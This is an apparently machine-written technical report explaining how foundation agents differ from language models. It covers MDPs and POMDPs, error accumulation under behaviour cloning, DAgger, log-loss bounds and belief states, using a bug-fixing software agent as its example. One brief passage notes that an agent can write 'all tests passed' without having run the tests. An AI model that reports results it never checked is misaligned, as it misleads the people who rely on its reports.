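# How foundation agents differ from foundation language models: action, feedback, partial observability and delayed consequences

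## What sets a foundation agent apart from a language model

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A foundation language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. A foundation agent uses a foundation model to choose actions in an environment, such as a computer or a game. After each action, the environment returns an observation, and the model chooses again. The same network can serve as a language model or as the model in an agent. In an agent, its outputs affect its later inputs, which engineers call a closed loop.

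### Describing a repair and making one

Suppose an online shop's software crashes whenever a customer applies a discount code to an empty basket, and someone files a bug report. One model reads the report and writes a paragraph suggesting that the function that totals the basket should check for an empty list before dividing by its length. The advice may be wrong, but the shop's code doesn't change until a person decides to follow it.

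A second model gets the same report and a container, a sealed-off copy of the shop's code and the software needed to run it. This model works by typing commands. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training software agents, lists the usual ones: `ls` and `cd` to move around the folders, `view` and `str_replace` to read and change files, `pytest` to run the tests, and `submit` to finish. After each command the container returns output, such as the contents of a file or an error log. The agent has to work this way because, as *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out, it does not know at the start which of possibly thousands of files matter. Suppose it finds the right function, adds the check, runs the tests, and gets a failure in the invoicing code, which relied on the old behaviour. The agent now has a second problem, which its own edit created and which was not in the bug report.

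*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes passive advice from active execution. The survey excludes chatbots that consult tools but only write instructions for a person. It does cover models that write code if an interpreter runs the code directly on the interface, even though both kinds of system output text.

The training of the first model is easy to state. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the quantity to maximise as

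$$J_{\text{pretraining}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right],$$

where $x$ is a text from the training collection, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token. The conditioning part, $x_{<t}$, is always the recorded text. If the record reads "the basket was empty" and the model had bet on "full", the model pays a penalty for that one token, and the next prediction starts from "empty" all the same. A bad guess during training never changes the text that follows it.

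The second model needs a different vocabulary, most of which comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn by trial and error. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to a probability for each action it could take next. After an error message that names a file, a sensible policy gives most of its probability to opening that file. A trajectory is the record of one attempt: the report, the first command, its output, the second command, and so on to the end. A reward is a number that scores what happened, for instance 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, define the return of a trajectory $\tau$ as the sum of its rewards,

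$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t,$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the step at which the attempt ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, looks at the returns, and changes the policy so that the expected return goes up.

### States and observations

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward rule $R(s_t,a_t)$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Chess nearly satisfies this assumption, because a player who takes over halfway through a game needs to know only the board position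 and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether castling is still allowed.

Unlike the chess player, the bug-fixing agent never sees the full state of its environment. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case by adding a set of observations and a rule $\Omega(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$ for which observation the agent receives. The environment still has a state that determines what can happen next, but the agent can't access it and must choose each action based on the history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\ldots,o_t)$ of its observations and actions. Its policy is therefore $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$.

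*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines these symbols for the kind of agent in the example. The hidden state is the complete software environment, including the file system, source code and running processes. An action is a command. An observation is the command's output and exit code, except for the first, which is the text of the bug report. All rewards are zero until the end. *ANTE* (2026) uses nearly the same formulation and specifies the final test. The agent's change succeeds only if it passes a suite of tests that the agent cannot see, some of which failed before the change and some of which already passed. In the shop example, a fix for the empty basket that breaks invoicing would score zero.

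Reading a file is an action too, and it shows why the observation rule has to include the action. The command `view` doesn't change the container, but its output depends on which file the agent asked for. So the agent partly decides what it observes. How much of the state is hidden varies a lot between settings. In the survey by Sager and colleagues, the observation might be a screenshot of the program in the foreground, while the state includes every process on the machine. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent that changes a customer record in a company's digital workspace and gets back a success message. The state may include millions of files and documents, plus service settings and system logs.

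### Where the term comes from

Researchers were combining pretrained models with decision making before they had agreed on a name for the result. The 2023 survey by Yang and colleagues described two research communities that had mostly worked separately. Reinforcement learning systems had beaten people at board games and video games, but they usually learned from scratch, and learning a single Atari game could take seven days of play on a graphics processor. Foundation models had broad knowledge, but they had acquired it from static images and text, including countless articles about how to play Atari games. To mark this difference, the survey used one symbol for an ordinary dataset and another for a dataset of interactive trajectories, which contain actions and rewards.

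Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, brought the phrase "foundation agent" to a wide audience in a TED talk, whose description Spencer (2024) quoted in *The Nvidia Patterns* in January 2024. Fan used the phrase to mean a single model that learns to act in different worlds. In Fan's account, a foundation agent would scale across many simulated realities, much as a language model scales across many texts. An agent that had mastered 10,000 simulated realities might treat the physical world as the next one.

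In *Position*, a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu, Lou and colleagues defined foundation agents by three characteristics. The first is a unified representation of the states, actions, feedback (such as rewards or goals) and environment dynamics in the decision process. A robot's joint angles and a game's score, for example, would need a common format. The second is a unified policy interface, so the same model makes decisions across tasks and domains, from robotics and games to healthcare. The third is interactive decision making in physical and virtual worlds, where the agent reasons about behaviour, handles chance and uncertainty, and may face other agents that cooperate or compete.

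Liu and colleagues listed several generalist systems as candidates but considered all of them still far from meeting this standard. One was Gato, a model with 1.18 billion parameters that controls robot arms, plays Atari games and answers questions about images. They also distinguished foundation agents from "LLM-based agents", which use a large language model (LLM) as the core of decision making and mainly carry out linguistic or knowledge-based tasks. In their view, a language model could be one component of a foundation agent but need not be its centre. They expected foundation agents to be difficult to develop because the state and action spaces of a robot and a hospital have very little in common, whereas language tasks already share text generation as a common interface.

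*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book by a different group, then made the concept more demanding. It organises agents around modules with counterparts in the human brain, including memory, emotion, goals and a model of the world. A section of the book's serialised reprint, RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), contrasts this notion with the 2024 one, which it says gives too little attention to mental states and goal-directed reasoning. Most later writers have instead loosened the term. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a foundation agent as any AI agent whose core decisions come from a general-purpose foundation model. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise applies the name to a pretrained language model in a loop that perceives,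 reasons and acts, with software engineering and computer use among its examples.

From here on, this report uses "foundation agent" in the looser sense of a system in which a general pretrained model chooses actions in an environment and receives observations in return. This sense fits the systems people have built and tested. It also doesn't assume that a system works well, which is a question for testing. It keeps the third of the three characteristics from 2024 and treats the other two as matters of degree. Those two are easy to achieve on a computer, where bug reports, commands and error logs are already text. But the term now covers very different systems, so a finding about agents that repair software may not apply to robots.

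The word "system" matters in that definition because a bare language model keeps nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore defines an agent as the model's parameters plus a scaffold, the software that runs commands, stores the results and selects what text the model receives next. Together they determine the policy. Two teams that use the same model with different scaffolds have different agents, and one agent may perform better because of its scaffold.

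### Three ways to train, side by side

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between answering and acting. In what the paper calls preference-based reinforcement fine-tuning, the model reads a prompt and writes a response, a scoring rule grades the response, and the episode ends. The paper describes this as a degenerate MDP with a one-step horizon, and models agentic reinforcement learning as a POMDP with many steps.

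Both sides of that comparison are kinds of reinforcement learning that start from a pretrained model. Reading it as "language model versus agent" leaves out the ordinary language model, so the table below adds pretraining as a third column.

| | Pretraining on text | Single-response reinforcement learning | Agentic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The recorded text so far, $x_{<t}$ | A single prompt, $s_0$ | A changing environment state $s_t$, of which the model receives only $o_t$ |
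| Actions | None; the model assigns probabilities to the next token | One complete text response, $a$ | Text, or an operation such as a tool call |
| Transitions | The record supplies the next token, whatever the model predicted | Certain: the response ends the episode | $s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Rewards | None; the recorded token is the target | One score, $r(a)$ | $R(s_t,a_t)$, for finishing the task or for progress towards it, otherwise zero |
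| Objective (to maximise) | $\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$ |

The three columns show two separate changes. Between the first and second columns, the training objective changes from imitating recorded text to maximizing a score, and the model starts learning from text it wrote itself. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) emphasizes that supervised training takes its situations from a dataset, while reinforcement learning takes them from the current model's trajectories. Between the second and third columns, an environment is added. A pretrained model that improves after agentic reinforcement learning has gone through both changes, so the improvement alone does not show which one caused it.

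The right-hand column also simplifies practice. It allows rewards along the way, but the bug-fixing agents in *ANTE* and the 2025 paper on software engineering agents get a single reward at the end, as a single-response model does. Zhang and colleagues require a discount factor below 1 for agents, but Yang and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that nearly all frameworks for training language models set it to exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues' formulas also have the agent choose its action from the current observation. It is safer to read the policy as depending on the whole history, because otherwise the bug-fixer could not use what it read in a file two commands ago.

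An agent can also be trained by prediction alone. For example, a model can learn from recordings of expert programmers to predict their next command. This method is called behaviour cloning, and the 2023 survey by Yang and colleagues gives its objective as minimising $\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ over the expert's recorded choices, which is the pretraining formula with commands in place of tokens. Zhang and colleagues even call pretraining itself behaviour cloning on static text. So whether a system is a foundation agent depends on how it runs rather than on how it was trained.

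### Is writing text already a sequence of decisions?

One can object that all this draws a line where there isn't one. A language model that writes an answer picks one token, then another, and each choice constrains the rest. That looks like a policy in an MDP, and formally it is one. *From r to Q* (2024) sets it out: the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule is

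$$s_{t+1}=(s_t,a_t),$$

the old text with the chosen token on the end. *CPGD* (2025) presents this token-level MDP as one of two common views of the same process, the other being the response-level view in which the whole answer counts as a single action. Zhang and colleagues use the response-level view for their one-step column. On the token-level view that column would have hundreds or thousands of steps, and the neat contrast between one step and many would disappear.

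The objection is right about the number of steps, but it doesn't account for what happens between them. In the token-level MDP, the state contains only the prompt and the tokens the model has already generated. Yang and colleagues observe that all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. In principle, the model could settle the entire answer before writing the first token and lose nothing, because it receives no new information along the way.

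Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, apply this point to much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models. They argue that the token-level MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem in which one sees a situation, makes a single choice and collects a payoff. On this view, generating the tokens constructs that choice and does not resemble navigating an environment. They ran experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Repeated supervised training on the model's own answers, sorted into correct and incorrect by a checker, performed about as well as GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Their argument assumes that states consist only of the model's own tokens and that training spreads the final reward evenly over all of them. The first assumption fails for an agent, but the second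 can still hold, because it is a choice made by whoever does the training.

Writing out the probability of a whole episode makes the difference visible. For a text response $y$ of length $n$ to a prompt $x$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and every factor belongs to the model. For an agent whose first observation is $o_0$,

$$p(\tau\mid o_0)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t),$$

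and the second factor in each step belongs to the environment. Training can change the agent's commands. It cannot change what the container returns to a given command in a given state.

That second factor also hides the state. Two copies of the shop's container might differ only in the version of one installed library, which the agent has never checked. Every command so far has printed the same thing in both. The agent now runs the tests, and they pass in one copy and fail in the other. The history and the action were identical, but the observation differs. This cannot happen in the token-level MDP, where the same text plus the same token always gives the same next state. It can happen here even if each copy is fully deterministic, because the agent doesn't know everything in the container. The best an agent can do is assign a probability to each state the container might be in, and theorists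 call this distribution a belief state.

A language model can write down what it expects a test run to print. If it writes "all tests passed" in a plain text answer, those words become part of the state, and the rest of the answer follows from them. An agent can write the same words without running the tests, but they don't fix any bugs in the code.

Some systems fall between a language model and an agent. In a long conversation, each user message depends on things the model cannot see, so a chatbot is in a closed loop even without tools. Yang and colleagues count dialogue as interaction for this reason in their 2023 survey. A model working through a long proof without tools can also ruin the whole answer with an early mistake that only becomes apparent at the end. It is therefore better to treat the step from language model to agent as several differences that often occur together.

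### Four differences

Foundation agents differ from language models in four ways: action, feedback, partial observability and delayed consequences. Each can occur without some of the others. A chess program acts and gets the result much later, but it sees the whole board. A web search brings in outside information but usually doesn't change the web. An experiment that moves a model from plain text to a busy software project changes all four at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the results.

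The first difference is that an agent's actions change its environment. If it deletes a file, the file stays deleted unless the agent restores it. A model trained only on text about commands learns from records of which commands people typed and what followed. Those records may be a poor guide to what would happen if the model typed the same commands in a situation where those people would have done something else.

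The second difference is feedback. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a wrong edit can produce error messages that may not appear in any record of an expert's work. The model can also use this feedback to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues call it feedback blindness when a language model receives a tool's result but repeats its earlier plan as if it had received nothing.

Partial observability means that the agent must act while seeing only part of its environment's state. It has to remember what earlier commands revealed, and sometimes it has to run a command just to get information, such as which version of a library is installed.

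The fourth difference is delayed consequences. The agent may change a shared function at its third command and see the resulting failure only at its fortieth, or never see it because the failure is in a hidden test. The final score of 0 then applies to all forty commands, though most of them may have been good.

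## Theory: how errors accumulate in a closed loop

Suppose a developer trains the bug-fixing agent by behaviour cloning on recordings of expert programmers. On a new bug, the agent does well for eleven commands, then edits the wrong file at the twelfth. The container now holds a half-changed program that no expert produced, and the next test run prints errors that appear in none of the recordings. Because the agent wasn't trained on this situation, it is more likely to make a mistake at the thirteenth command than it was at the twelfth, and another mistake would take it further from the recordings.

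Error accumulation in a closed loop is a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in a model's training data and the ones it meets in use. Here the model's own actions cause the mismatch, though it often comes from outside, as when a camera system trained in summer is used in winter. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that supervised learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and that a learned policy breaks this assumption by influencing its own future inputs. A language model has a version of this problem too, because it generates text by continuing from its own tokens, including the bad ones.

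### What a 1% error rate costs

How much damage this does depends on whether the agent can get back on track. Take an agent that has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it is in familiar territory, and suppose first that a single mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the task. If the mistake comes at step $t$ of $H$, the agent loses that step and all the later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this informal argument to explain the classical theory. With $\epsilon$ for the error rate, the average number of lost steps is

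$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1).$$

Now suppose instead that the agent can undo any mistake at the cost of one step. The average loss is then just $\epsilon H$.

| Length of task | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, one-step recovery | Chance of no mistake at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 steps | 37 | 1 | 37% |

Without recovery, doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and about twice as much left to lose each time. At 100 steps the growth has slowed a little, since an agent can't lose more steps than the task has. With recovery, a task ten times as long costs ten times as much. (The two 37s in the last row agree only because 1% of 100 steps is 1.)

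The last column uses a simpler model, which asks only whether the agent finishes without any mistake. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task an agent can complete with a success rate of $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}.$$

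For a success rate of $s=0.5$, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can manage about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the feasible task considerably. If the 99% agent must succeed 80% of the time, it can manage only about 22 steps.

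Sinha and colleagues state two assumptions behind the formula: accuracy per step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the agent never corrects itself. Distribution shift violates the first assumption because accuracy should fall after a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues found that models err more often once their own errors are in the context. An agent violates the second assumption when it reads an error message and fixes its edit. The first violation lowers performance and the second raises it, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how well a real agent performs.

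### The square of the horizon

The classical result makes the lost-agent story precise. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which a cloned policy departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert reaches. If each step can cost at most 1, Ross and Bagnell proved that the cloned policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$H^2\epsilon.$$

A bound like this could be needlessly pessimistic. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that it isn't, since there are problems on which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the horizon. One of their examples, from earlier work by Kääriäinen, involves nothing but sequence prediction. A model predicts each item from the one before and errs with probability $\epsilon$ when someone feeds it the correct previous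 item. When it has to run on its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes over $H$ items is

$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

The formula fits tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, where one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 100 items, it gives about 29 mistakes on average. The same model would average 1 mistake if the record supplied the correct previous answer each time, as in pretraining.

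These results take $\epsilon$ as given, but a developer would rather know how many demonstrations to collect. Rajaraman and colleagues answered this for environments small enough to list every state. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, behaviour cloning falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap, up to a constant factor, even if it can act in the environment and question the expert along the way. Their proof relies on states the learner never visited in training, where it knows neither what the expert would do nor what any action leads to. An environment can be designed so that a wrong guess in such a state reduces reward for the rest of the episode.

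If the learner knows the environment's exact transition rule, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm reduces the dependence on the horizon from $H^2$ to at most $H^{3/2}$. A programmer who can predict what a command will do has a similar advantage, though nobody has an exact transition rule for a company's software.

### Letting the expert correct the learner

One remedy for demonstrations that lack the learner's mistakes is to collect data while the learner acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does this in rounds. It starts with a policy cloned from the expert's demonstrations and runs it in the environment. The expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats. In early rounds the expert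 can take over for a share of the steps, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

In the bug example, the programmer would see the half-changed program and the strange errors, then type the command that restores the file. After training on enough such cases, the agent has seen both the broken states and how to recover from them.

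The theory says when this pays. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the learner's own situations, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine an episode in which the expert does everything, then one in which the learner does the first step and the expert the rest, then one in which the learner does the first two, and so on. Each change hands one more step to the learner. It matters only if the learner and the expert would choose differently at that step, and then it costs at most $u$. Adding up all $H$ changes gives

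$$\text{learner's cost}\le\text{expert's cost}+uH\epsilon.$$

The bound therefore depends on $u$, which measures how hard mistakes are to recover from. If the expert can repair any slip within a few steps, such as a bad edit to a file under version control, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, even the expert can't complete the task, so $u$ is as large as the number of steps remaining and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. DAgger's guarantee is consistent with the lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues because the worst-case environments behind that lower bound don't allow recovery.

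Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. The guarantee still requires that some policy available to the learner does well in the situations the learner gets into, and that the expert is available to give good advice in situations it would never have reached by itself.

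### The logarithmic loss

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra challenged the classical analysis, which counts wrong actions. They instead analysed the loss that developers minimise, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ summed over the steps of each demonstration, which is also the loss of next-token prediction. They found that with this loss, and under some assumptions, the penalty for a long horizon can shrink or disappear.

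The argument starts from the probability of an episode, which is a product of the policy's factors and the environment's. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum are the same whichever policy one considers. So the policy with the lowest summed loss is also the policy that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable. It is a maximum likelihood estimate, and statisticians have long known how fast those converge. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result as

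$$D^2(\mathbb P^{\hat\pi},\mathbb P^{\pi^*})\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the trajectory distributions of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$. The right side contains the number of demonstrations $n$, the number of policies the learner could have ended up with $|\Pi|$, and the chance that the bound fails $\delta$, but not the horizon.

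The other half of the argument uses this distance to bound the lost reward. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$ and the expert is deterministic, the learner's shortfall is at most a constant times $R$ times the squared distance, so it is of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the bound becomes $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, which falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate but still has no separate horizon term. When every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. When the only reward is a 0 or 1 from a test at the end, as for the bug-fixing agent, $R$ is 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

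This result and the square of the horizon can both be true because a longer demonstration also teaches more. If one network with one set of parameters chooses every action, a 100-step demonstration gives it ten times as many examples as a 10-step one, and its error rate per step can fall accordingly, say from 0.5% to 0.05%. Then $0.995^{10}$ and $0.9995^{100}$ are both about 95%. The formula $p^t$ still holds, but $p$ rises as $t$ grows. In the lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues, a learner may need to learn a separate rule for each time step. In that case $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$, and the error again grows with the square of the horizon.

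The same reasoning shows two limits of the result. A model trained on 10-step demonstrations keeps the error rate it learned from them when it is given a 100-step task. The bound can also be large even though it doesn't depend on the horizon, because $|\Pi|$ is enormous for a network with billions of parameters.

Foster and colleagues also found in experiments that the learner's shortfall stayed roughly flat as episodes grew longer, both on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for language models, which were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and to solve GSM8K problems. When the teacher was reliable, models that only imitated its recorded answers did about as well as models that got the teacher's feedback on their own attempts.

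### Assumptions that real agents break

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, shares parameters across steps, faces a limited total reward, and observes the state on which the expert acted. Language-model agents usually meet the second and third conditions automatically. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses the same weights at every step, and a pass-or-fail test limits the total reward to 1. It is harder to ensure that the agent can represent the expert's policy and observe the state on which the expert acted.

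A small model that imitates a much larger one may be unable to reproduce the larger model's choices with any setting of its parameters, a problem theorists call misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues built examples in which the best available policy is within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, while next-token prediction finds a policy whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a maximum. The error again grows with the horizon $H$, and more data doesn't prevent this. They also proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including online algorithms such as DAgger, amplifies the error by a factor of at least order $H$ in the worst case. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this amplification, but extracting it seems to require impractical amounts of computation. For one simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues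 showed that under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can do much better.

That barrier applies to matching the expert's behaviour, but an agent may only need to match its results. An expert programmer might open the log before the configuration file when either order would work, and a small model that uses capacity to copy such habits has less left for what matters. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) therefore assume only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each possible action if the expert carries on from there. They proved that a learner can then match the expert's return efficiently, provided it can query the expert along its own trajectories. No algorithm can do this in general from recordings alone without needing more data as the expert's policy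 becomes more complex or the number of states grows. They tested the idea on standard control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide and progressively narrower learners, using ten expert trajectories or ten rounds of queries. Their method, OVI, did better than behaviour cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the learner was much smaller than the expert. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the networks were tiny, so it doesn't show that the result holds for a language model that repairs software.

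Even a learner that could represent the expert perfectly may have poor demonstrations to learn from. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who usually takes the right action but takes a corrupted one with probability $\eta$. A recording of $H$ steps contains no corruption with probability $(1-\eta)^H$, and they proved that the number of recordings needed to match the clean expert can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. For a 5% corruption rate, that factor is about 170 at 100 steps and about $2\times10^{22}$ at 1,000. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert about its own situations, and knows how the corruption works, the number of rounds it needs grows only with about the square of the horizon. In their experiments, learning online beat learning from recordings by a wide margin when they corrupted 20% of the teacher's actions in the addition task and, for GSM8K, raised the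 teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which makes its output more random. This seems a realistic worry for agents, since the demonstrations often come from another model that makes mistakes.

Of the theory's assumptions, the one the bug-fixing agent most clearly violates is that it can observe the state. An expert who knows which library version the server runs may take a shortcut that looks arbitrary to an agent without that knowledge, and copying it would be risky. Using the agent's history in place of the state also worsens distribution shift. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) notes that the shift can affect everything in the context, including the agent's earlier reasoning and commands. If the agent makes three failed edits and reverses them all, the files are back as they were, but its context now contains three failures that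 no expert's record would include.

### When actions are continuous

The results on the logarithmic loss concern actions chosen from a list, such as tokens or commands. The theoretical results are much less favorable for continuous actions, such as the angles and forces of a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which the effect of any small disturbance dies away exponentially fast, whether or not the expert is in control. It proves that even in these systems, and with a smooth, deterministic expert, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

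Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time, so it doesn't help when actions are continuous. A learner can match the expert exactly when choosing between `view` and `pytest`. But if the expert turns a joint by 30 degrees and the learner by 30.001, their deterministic policies are as far apart in Hellinger distance as any two distributions can be. Exact agreement is out of reach here, so the effect of small disagreements matters. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the data. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. The learner therefore has to commit to some way of correcting errors, and in one of the two systems its corrections make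 small errors grow.

The result covers any algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data, but only for policies of this simple kind. Simchowitz and colleagues found two ways round it that roboticists already use: action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions and carries them out without new observations in between, and diffusion policies, which generate actions with a more flexible kind of randomness. In their simulation, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on the same lower bound to argue for chunking and for deliberately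 exploratory demonstrations. However, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, no method can avoid exponential growth in error without further interaction.

Foundation models for robots often turn movements into tokens, for instance by dividing each joint's range into bins. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) found that this partly restores the better guarantees for discrete actions. If the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth, meaning that it gives similar probabilities to actions in similar states, the loss in performance from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon. Simple bins preserve this smoothness better than learned sets of tokens, which can fail badly in use even when their rounding error on the expert's data is small.

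### What happens with software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested training on the learner's own situations in software agents, whose actions are discrete. Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to repair software from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. At each turn either the student or the teacher acted, with the teacher's share declining over training, and the teacher supplied the label every time. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8%. The best of the other training methods compared was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and the teacher scores its tokens. It reached 23.4% and 26.2%. Both methods apply the teacher's guidance to the student's own situations, and both did better than plain imitation of the teacher's successful trajectories,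 as the theory of distribution shift predicts. The further gain over on-policy distillation has another explanation, which is that a weak student acting alone mostly produces failed attempts for the teacher to score.

On-policy distillation doesn't always have an advantage. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on the teachers' trajectories recovered their abilities about as well. It also cites earlier work in which the two methods performed similarly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. One would expect Foster and colleagues' result to apply in roughly this case, because such a student can probably represent its teacher's policy.

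A teacher's advice can also get worse in the situations where the student needs it. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, cite experiments in which guidance became less effective as the student's existing text grew longer. DAgger's analysis assumes an expert who knows what to do in every situation the learner can create. A teacher model that has rarely seen a program in the state the student left it in has a distribution shift of its own.

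## Theory: acting on incomplete information

Most guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the learner sees everything the expert acted on, but the bug-fixing agent often doesn't. Suppose the shop's code rounds prices with a library whose newest version rounds them differently. The right repair depends on which version the live server runs, but that information is in neither the bug report nor the code. The agent can guess the version or run a command to find out.

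### Belief states

The agent's belief state gives a probability $b_t(s)$ to each state $s$ that the environment might be in at step $t$. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about what the agent is like inside.) If the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\frac{\Omega(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_t(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b_t,a)}.$$

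The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, averaged over the states the environment might have started from. The factor $\Omega$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

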